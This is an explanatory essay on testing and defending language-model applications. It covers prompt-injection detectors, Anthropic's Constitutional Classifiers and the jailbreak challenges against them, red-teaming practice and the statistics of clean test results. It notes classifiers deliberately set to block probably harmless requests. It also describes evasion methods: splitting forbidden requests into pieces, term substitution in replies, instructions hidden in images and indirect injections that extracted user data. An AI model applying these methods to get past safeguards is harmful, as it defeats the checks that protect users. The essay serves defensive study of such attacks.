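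Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, 32.1% of these harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower, so few lay near any sensible threshold. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the 872 prompts from public datasets, requiring an F1 score of at least 0.95 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real). The lowest false positive rate any of their detectors reached averaged 22.6%. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms, but a company's security staff write this kind of text every day.

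### Retraining and better training data

Li and Liu reduced the trigger-word problem by feeding InjecGuard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

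The improvement may not extend far beyond the kind of text used for retraining. Shire and Kim also added harmless, attack-like examples to their training data, which almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written for the benchmark, but many remained on the prompts from public datasets. PIGuard, which already includes Li and Liu's fix, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. The format of tool output seems to be part of the cause. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

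Detectors trained on more suitable text do much better. The Horizon-Labs detector, released in 2026 and trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 82.2% of the injections. It caught all of them on a simulated customer service benchmark. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also rarely flagged harmless outputs on either benchmark, a great improvement on its predecessor. However, Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA. Liu also used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the detector would get more through.

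Instead of training a detector, a team can also ask a general language model to judge each text, but the results depend heavily on the model's instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the judge detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of its instructions. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of a set of harmless emails, so it would have stopped most of the email assistant's work.

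### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best evidence that learned detectors can withstand skilled attackers. It developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and replies of both kinds, and the researchers varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies on these texts. The reply classifier updates its score after every token and stops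 the reply once the score passes a threshold. Users can read the answer as the model writes it, and they are less likely to receive a complete forbidden answer, as users of some of the Chinese chat services did.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

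Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of its classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation.

People did better than the generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days. By the end, four participants had got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. The conditions favoured participants, because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough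 and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to the weaknesses that attackers found. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless pieces for the model to reassemble. Others told the model to replace dangerous terms in its reply with innocent ones, so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt.

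This caught more attacks but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the compute-heavy classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses the protected model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

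| System | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious flaw here means an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation. The counts are too small to show that it is more secure than the two systems above it in the table. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had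 no probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The two stages deal with the base-rate problem unusually well. In a million messages, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would refuse about 500. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but doesn't affect the user. If 90 of the 500 refused messages were real attacks, 18% of the refusals would be correct, compared with under 1% of the alarms in the earlier example.

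The probe also avoids one assumption behind the impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues, which concerns filters that are much weaker than the model and can't use its weights. The protected model has already done the heavy computation needed to interpret the text before the probe produces a score. This removes some of the imbalance that ciphers exploit, though it doesn't prove that the probe is secure.

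### What an ordinary application can expect

This success depends largely on how narrow the forbidden subject is. Few people ask a chatbot about making nerve agents, so a strict classifier inconveniences few users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, where harmless and forbidden requests look more alike.

Anthropic later used broader classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sending queries on certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, to a less capable model. These safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, which isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries because a session can contain many queries. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch.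 Outside evaluators then had trouble testing the model, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one benchmark the less capable model took over every time. In biology, Anthropic started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one.

Prompt injection is broader still, because an injection can be about anything. Some injections, like Blue41's routing note, read like ordinary office email. Liu found that most detectors also missed injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task.

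The attacker's job is easier too. Someone who wants the email assistant to enter a false invoice needs it to do one simple thing once, while a universal jailbreak has to get long, accurate answers to many questions from the model. Disguising those requests can also make the model worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a test of difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

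Anthropic also had its own language models to turn into classifiers, real traffic for measuring how often they refused ordinary requests, and money to reward outside attackers. It could use the protected model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't access. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the choice such a company faces between a fast filter that is weaker than the model and a strong one that makes every request slower and more expensive. The provider's own classifiers may still protect the application, but one trained to recognise weapons instructions won't stop a false invoice.

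Even an excellent detector protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

For the email assistant, a recent detector trained on tool output would probably catch many more attacks than the 200 phrases. The company can estimate the false positive rate before switching the detector on by running it over last year's mailbox and counting the alarms, since nearly all of those emails are harmless. Estimating how many attacks it would catch is harder, because the company first needs people who can attack the detector well.

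## What informal human red teaming finds and misses

People skilled at attacking language model applications are in high demand and low supply, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an automated testing tool. Companies therefore often ask their own staff to attack their applications.

The company with the email assistant red teamed it informally in the week before launch. A manager asked six colleagues to try to make the assistant misbehave. Most of them worked in the chat window, typing a request and rewording it a few times if the assistant refused. They agreed to post screenshots of any alarming replies in a group chat. Nobody posted one, and after two days they reported that all 60 of their attempts had failed.

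Each decision the manager had made limited what the staff could find: whom to invite, what to tell them, how long to give them, which interface they would use and what they would write down.

### People, instructions and time

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. On another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Eleven interviewees described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release.

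By then a serious finding is unwelcome, because fixing it could delay the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the back end of a weather forecasting system and paused its sensors, and furious managers ordered the team to stop attacking.

Instructions can narrow a test just as much. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. This test has the same weakness as a keyword filter, since it can't detect a harmful reply that avoids the listed terms. The manager also told testers to skip attacks already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed them, although a real attacker would probably try those first.

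Knowing the system well can also hinder testers. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs related to that training and become less creative. Inside knowledge helps an attacker get round a defence, but staff who helped write the 200 banned phrases may spend their two days checking those phrases. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, reports similar criticisms of in-house teams: they know too much about what they are testing, use the developers' own categories of harm, and have members who are too alike.

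The seventeen interviews show that a team can spend days on a test without being free to find anything serious, but they are too few to show how common these problems are.

Short sessions push testers towards easy targets. In the six red teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and people at a live event could do only one task. Both groups mostly attacked areas where they could succeed quickly, so the harder areas may have gone untested. Two of the exercises, by contrast, ran for six or seven months before the model's release.

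### Returning to what works

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how 324 US crowdworkers attacked a chatbot. Researchers at Anthropic ran the study before the release of ChatGPT, on models far weaker than today's, but the workers' behaviour is still informative. The researchers told the workers to make the chatbot "behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. Each worker wrote down a plan before each conversation, chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

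The crowd produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote around 80% of them. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working faster. Some settled on a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, this template produces 520 attempts. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how many different ideas a crowd has tried.

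The crowd also missed whole categories of attack. For example, Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models were trained partly on Python code. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions but kept them open-ended to encourage creativity, and they admit that they don't know the right balance between open-ended and specific instructions.

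People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure. Testers of the email assistant can judge success more easily, but only if they check whether a false invoice entered the accounts system instead of going by how alarming the reply sounds.

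Automated attackers can also repeat themselves. He and colleagues found that language models trained by trial and error to attack agents could satisfy a requirement for variety by rewording a few strategies, probably because the training rewarded repeating a known strategy as much as discovering a new one. The researchers therefore added a reward for successful attacks that differed from earlier ones. A company can apply the same idea by asking its staff for a new technique each time.

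### Beyond the chat window

Informal testers tend to type into the chat window because it is the easiest part of the product to reach. For the email assistant, this mostly simulates an attack by an employee, but the company should worry about a fraudster who can only send email. To simulate that attack, a tester has to set up an outside account, write a plausible email, connect the assistant to a test copy of the accounts system, and check what the assistant entered there. This takes much longer than typing a request.

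*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the more careful approach of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. For each attack, the team describes the system, the person the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. In one example, an indirect injection makes an email assistant show the user a malicious link.

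The team recommends starting with a possible impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. If the company had started with a false invoice in the accounts system, it would soon have considered supplier emails and attachments, and might never have got to the chat window.

Some of the team's findings came from parts of a product that a typed conversation doesn't test. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were written in an image. In another operation, the team first used instructions in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that ran them. Running the script extracted private user data. The team wrote all these injections by hand.

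Sometimes the weakness is in the software around the model. In one case Microsoft published, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the server send requests to the internal network, which outsiders can't normally reach. Security engineers have known about this kind of flaw for years, but nobody would find it by talking to the model. Microsoft chose which cases to publish and doesn't say how often it finds such flaws, so the cases show only that testing the whole product can reveal problems that a chat session misses.

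Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, go further and object to testing only what developers have already built. They want red teams to attack the model and also examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how the components might interact unexpectedly and whether people might rely on the product too much. At that point, someone might have asked why the email assistant had to enter invoices without anyone's approval, a question that sixty attempts to trick the finished product were unlikely to raise. However, a definition this broad covers much of ordinary risk management, so it could make it even harder to know what a company means when it says it has red-teamed a product.

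### One message, one language, one try

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks, most of them PhD students. Nineteen studied only single-message attacks. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse a direct request for something dangerous but answer it over several messages that conceal the purpose.

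Most testing is also in English, according to Majumdar and colleagues. How much this matters depends on the defence. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although the later stages of training had used only English. It left open whether this holds for languages with less training text. An interviewee in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that a model can be safe in any single language and still be vulnerable to a sentence that mixes several. A list of blocked English phrases doesn't work in other languages at all, which 60 attempts in English would never reveal.

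The output of language models is also partly random, so an attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Some interviewees found it hard to decide whether an inconsistent attack should count as an attack. The email attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI described worked half the time, so about half of the testers who tried it once would have concluded that it didn't work. If an attack works one time in ten, nine out of ten testers who try it once would see it fail, but a criminal can send the same email to a hundred companies.

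Repeating prompts by hand is tedious, which is one reason to automate part of red teaming. When Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias, they ran each prompt 50 times. They also built a tool, PyRIT, partly to estimate how likely a particular failure is.

### Results that nobody can check later

Suppose one of the 60 attempts had worked and the only record was a screenshot of the reply. The developers change the system prompt, try a similar attack and get a refusal. They can't tell whether their change worked, whether the new attack was weaker, or whether the model refused by chance.

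Derczynski and colleagues point out that providers update models in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so an attack can stop working even though the company using the model has changed nothing. They describe informal testing as difficult to replicate and entirely dependent on the testers' skill and creativity. Their tool, garak, saves each prompt with its settings, the model's replies and an automatic assessment of those replies. A person testing by hand could record most of this in a spreadsheet.

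Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a "performative exercise" unless the company ranks the problems it uncovers, fixes them, and checks that the fixes work and don't cause new problems.

Recording what nobody tried is harder, because the possibilities are unlimited. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) compare the problem to ordinary software testing, where the number of routes through a program grows exponentially. A program with 20 yes-or-no choices can have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) routes, and a language model accepts far more inputs than that.

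Testers can still list the broad options. For the email assistant, four entry points (chat, email text, attachments and supplier records), three attacker goals and two languages make 24 combinations. The 60 attempts could have covered each combination at least twice or all fallen into one, and the company has no way to find out how they were spread.

Two red teams can reach different conclusions about the same product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's results depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that a team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

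### Six cases and the charge of security theatre

To examine what red teaming involves in practice, Feffer and colleagues used public reports and news stories about six exercises.

| System tested | Organiser | Attackers | Attacks published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | None |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts | Some examples |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models | Some examples |
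| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Experts | None |
| Several models | DEF CON, a hacker conference | Attendees | None |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | All 38,961 |

These exercises more often had broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, than specific ones. The organisers hoped that broad goals would encourage variety, but people with little time kept returning to the same easy areas, as in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment (the last case in the table).

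Only half of the organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour. Caution is reasonable because published attacks can help attackers, but Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should at least identify important risks they knowingly left untested. None of the six disclosed the full cost, which makes it hard for outsiders to plan similar work.

Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, possibly because an internal team has conflicting interests and may never recommend stopping a release, while an external team may recommend it but can't enforce it. The developers may also have fixed the worst problems before release, but the public reports often gave too little detail to tell.

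The research literature was just as varied. Of 104 papers on red teaming and related methods, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, 19 dealt with risks that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data, 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Most of the papers therefore did not address the concerns of a company worried about stolen data and false invoices. Some papers relied on people writing prompts by hand, and others used algorithms to search for attacks. The assumed attackers ranged from someone who can only send prompts to someone who can tamper with the training data.

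Feffer and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Their criticism is limited to the use of red teaming, as public documents define it, as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns about a model's safety, which they write "verges on security theater". They consider the tests themselves necessary but perhaps insufficient, and they don't claim to know everything that companies do in private.

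Six public cases are a small sample, and some practices have improved since 2024. For example, Anthropic's later reports on its classifiers give the number of attempts, an estimate of the hours attackers spent, and a definition of a serious flaw. But the criticism would still apply if the email company told its customers only that it had red-teamed the assistant, because they would feel reassured about risks that nobody had tested.

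### What people find without a list

The six cases are also a good argument for open-ended testing, because in each one red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Ordinary people attacking a model in conversation can cast doubt on a safety measure that looked effective in a fixed test. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that showing a model 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made it much less toxic. But when Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack this model, the crowdworkers succeeded, by their own ratings, about as often as they did against a plain one.

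In their own informal experiments, the researchers then asked a chatbot trained to be helpful to play a malevolent character, and it gave harmful and offensive replies. The crowd's 38,961 attacks did not include this approach, so a checklist based only on them would have omitted role-play, which later became one of the best-known kinds of jailbreak. The crowd's attacks were also hard to classify: reviewers had 20 topic labels but often had to choose "Other".

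People also bring cultural and specialist knowledge to red teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which human red teams were better at uncovering stereotypes that depend on context or culture. Members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Microsoft's team relies on specialists to assess replies about subjects such as medicine, where it finds a language model's judgement less reliable.

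For the email assistant, the specialist is an accounts clerk, who knows what a convincing false invoice looks like and which suppliers have recently changed banks. Testers rarely seem to ask for this kind of help. None of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

Testing by hand needs no special tools, and simple attacks often succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, methods that use a model's internal calculations to optimise an attack. Those methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide.

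*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to solve 30 attack challenges on an online platform. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but successful manual attacts were typically about five times faster. Manual attacks also sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled to begin with, so automation may not explain the whole difference in success. Today's models are much more capable attackers than those available in early 2025.

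Comparisons like this can understate what skilled people can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average success rate may be lower than that of the best human attackers.

### When to start with an informal session

An informal red-teaming session is the right first step when a team has a new product, or has added a tool or data source to an existing one, and doesn't yet know what could go wrong. It takes a few hours and requires no threat model or testing software.

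The best time to red team the email assistant was as soon as a prototype could read a mailbox, when the developers could still change the design easily. The company could have invited an accounts clerk, someone from customer support and a developer from another project to attack it for an afternoon. They would have needed an outside email account, a test copy of the accounts system, and a shared document to record the exact text of each attempt, the version of the assistant and what it did. The organiser could have asked them to try a new idea each time, and to repeat several times any attack that nearly worked.

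If one of the testers' emails had got a false invoice into the test system, the company would have known that the weakness existed, and the developers could have started on a fix the same day. The company would have learned much less from sixty failed attempts, so an informal session is a poor final check before launch. Microsoft's team instead uses repeated rounds of attack and repair, and still says that securing an AI system is never complete.

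A red teaming session can produce useful questions even if every attack fails. A clerk taking part might ask what happens if a new supplier puts an instruction in the address field of its registration form. If the developers had never considered that field an entry point, they can add it to their list for a systematic test.

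## What a test that finds nothing can prove

The email company launched its assistant because 60 attempts to misuse it had all failed. Suppose for now that the attempts were independent and that each had the same chance, p, of succeeding. The probability that all 60 fail is then (1 − p)⁶⁰. If p were 10%, that would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the test is good evidence that attempts like these succeed less than 10% of the time.

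A clean result from 60 attempts is much weaker evidence against smaller values of p, the success rate per attempt. By convention, statisticians use the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. This is the 95% upper bound, and the test can't rule out any success rate below it. For n failures in a row, the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 60 attempts, that gives 5%.

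Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley, who asked in the title of a 1983 article whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. Under the rule, a surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can't exclude a complication that affects one patient in 20.

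If the true success rate of attacks were 1%, the staff's 60 attempts would have had a 55% chance of finding nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 independent attempts if the true rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, nonetheless argues against dismissing clean results. Someone who initially thinks success rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely should consider the lower rate nearly 14 times as likely after 520 clean attempts. After the email company's 60 attempts, they should consider it only 1.35 times as likely. A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures, but a test of practical size provides almost no evidence about very rare ones.

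### How repetition favours the attacker

The company's defence fails if a single attack succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 60 test attempts all fail | Chance that 100 attacks succeed at least once | Chance that 1,000 attacks succeed at least once |
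| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.6% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the true success rate were 0.1%, the company's test would almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would probably succeed at least once. Sending that many takes a short program and very little money, so the staff couldn't keep up by typing for another two days.

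The formula doesn't apply to every kind of repetition. Suppose one company in a hundred uses an assistant that always obeys a certain email, and the other companies' assistants never do. The average success rate is again 1%, but sending the email 100 times to one company works no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) similarly argues that a success rate over many automated attacks is meaningful only if the attempts differ. The difference can come from varying the attack or from randomness in the model or its defences.

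### Why a success rate needs a number of attempts

A report that an attack "succeeds 2% of the time" could describe a nearly harmless weakness or a serious one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without jailbreaks. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers to each of the same requests, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Testing one answer per request made the two models look equally safe, although Llama was noticeably more likely to give a harmful answer under repeated attempts.

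The number of attempts can also determine which attack looks strongest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 50 harmful requests. Against one model, a method that keeps rewriting the request beat one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting method could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the fictional scenario got only one. When the researchers limited both to five, the fictional scenario won by 50 percentage points. They also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting method ran, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

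Readers also need to know what the percentage counts. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual answers, and the figure doesn't show what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

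Repetition multiplies scoring mistakes too. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, a batch of 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, each 100 times. A keyword rule that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success recorded a success for all 50 requests. A language model that judged the content of the replies recorded a success for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

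### When sixty attempts count as fewer

The 4.9% bound assumes that the 60 attempts were independent, but they almost certainly weren't, since many were rewordings of a refused request. An assistant that refuses to reveal its system prompt will probably refuse again when the same person adds "please", so the second refusal tells us little new.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attempts per idea and ρ measures how closely the results of attempts based on the same idea agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the staff had 12 ideas and tried each in five wordings, and ρ was 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 60 attempts would then count as about 20, and the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to about 14%.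 If ρ was 1, they would count as 12, and the bound would be 22%.

Kaur warns that this adjustment is approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly. With either method, the company can't estimate ρ from its own test, because 60 identical results contain no variation to compare. It would have to use a value from a test in which some attacks worked. Rewording can sometimes be worthwhile too. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

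The number of trials falls further when testers learn as they go. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person, starting again without the first person's notes. By that standard, the six colleagues ran at most six trials. Six failures give an upper bound of 39% on the chance that a seventh colleague, working in the same way for the same time, would get through.

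However, one trial by a skilled person can provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts. Kaur imagines a team that would break 90% of dangerously weak products but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails, the odds that the product is acceptable improve ninefold. If a second team would break the same 90% of weak products but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure improves the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

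A company can estimate the first of these percentages by having testers attack a positive control, a product it already knows is weak. The email company could plant a flaw in a copy of the assistant and ask the staff to attack the copy without telling them where the flaw is. If most of them missed it, their failure to find a flaw in the real assistant would be only weak evidence that it is secure.

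### Why random sampling misrepresents an attacker

The zero-failure bound works well for accidental errors. If the company replays 300 randomly chosen emails from last year and none causes a wrong entry in the accounts, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar emails would. Next year's ordinary emails should resemble last year's, because nobody writes them to defeat the assistant.

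The bound covers only further attempts drawn from the same population as the test, and emails that a fraudster writes to defeat the assistant may not belong to that population. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in another population without some assumption linking the two. Suppose the assistant obeys any instruction in the address field of a supplier's registration form. If the staff never use that field in their tests, their true success rate could be zero, and 60,000 clean attempts would measure it correctly, but a fraudster who tried the field would succeed every time.

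The test poorly represents even a fraudster who sticks to ordinary email, since staff made most of their attempts through the chat window. If only five attempts came in as emails from outside, the upper bound for that route is 45%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60%, which is why Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to larger samples.) If none did, the test places no limit on the risk from email. The company can't tell which case applies without a record of how each attempt was sent.

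Attackers abandon ideas that fail and pursue ones that nearly work, so they often beat a defence that has passed a fixed test. A few hundred attempts chosen this way can reach a weakness that random sampling would find once in a million attempts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Observing every rare failure directly would take too many tests, even when the attacker only makes repeated attempts. Several groups have therefore tried to predict the results of very large tests from small ones.

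*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made small random changes to each request until the model complied or the attempts ran out. The share of requests that succeeded within N attempts, S, roughly followed the curve −ln S = aN^(−b), with a and b fitted separately for each model. The researchers could forecast the attack's performance from a tenth of the attempts. With the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.3, S is 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. If every request had the same 5% chance on each attempt, more than 99% of them would succeed within 100 attempts. The curve rises more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

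*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the forecasts by modelling these differences in difficulty. A naive forecast uses each request's success rate over 100 attempts as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it treats any request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed, the same mistake the email company made. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve describing how success rates vary between requests, which allows for rates that are tiny but not zero.

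They forecast the share of requests that will succeed within N attempts as 1 − (1 − Sₙ)(n/N)^α, where Sₙ is the share that succeeded within n attempts and α comes from the fitted curve. If 60% succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

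Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve for much larger numbers of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, so the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded eventually falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. If so, a developer who extended the simpler curve would underestimate a very persistent attacker. The 2024 work reported a hint of this in its data for GPT-4o. Biroli fitted a five-parameter alternative to data from small open-weight models, using at most 100 altered versions of each request, and extrapolated it to 10,000. This alternative assumes that an attacker makes every change independently, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step.

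A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst of users' many requests will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test request would produce a forbidden output. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses every time someone tries the request. They converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests scoring higher. The points lay close to a straight line, which they extended to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

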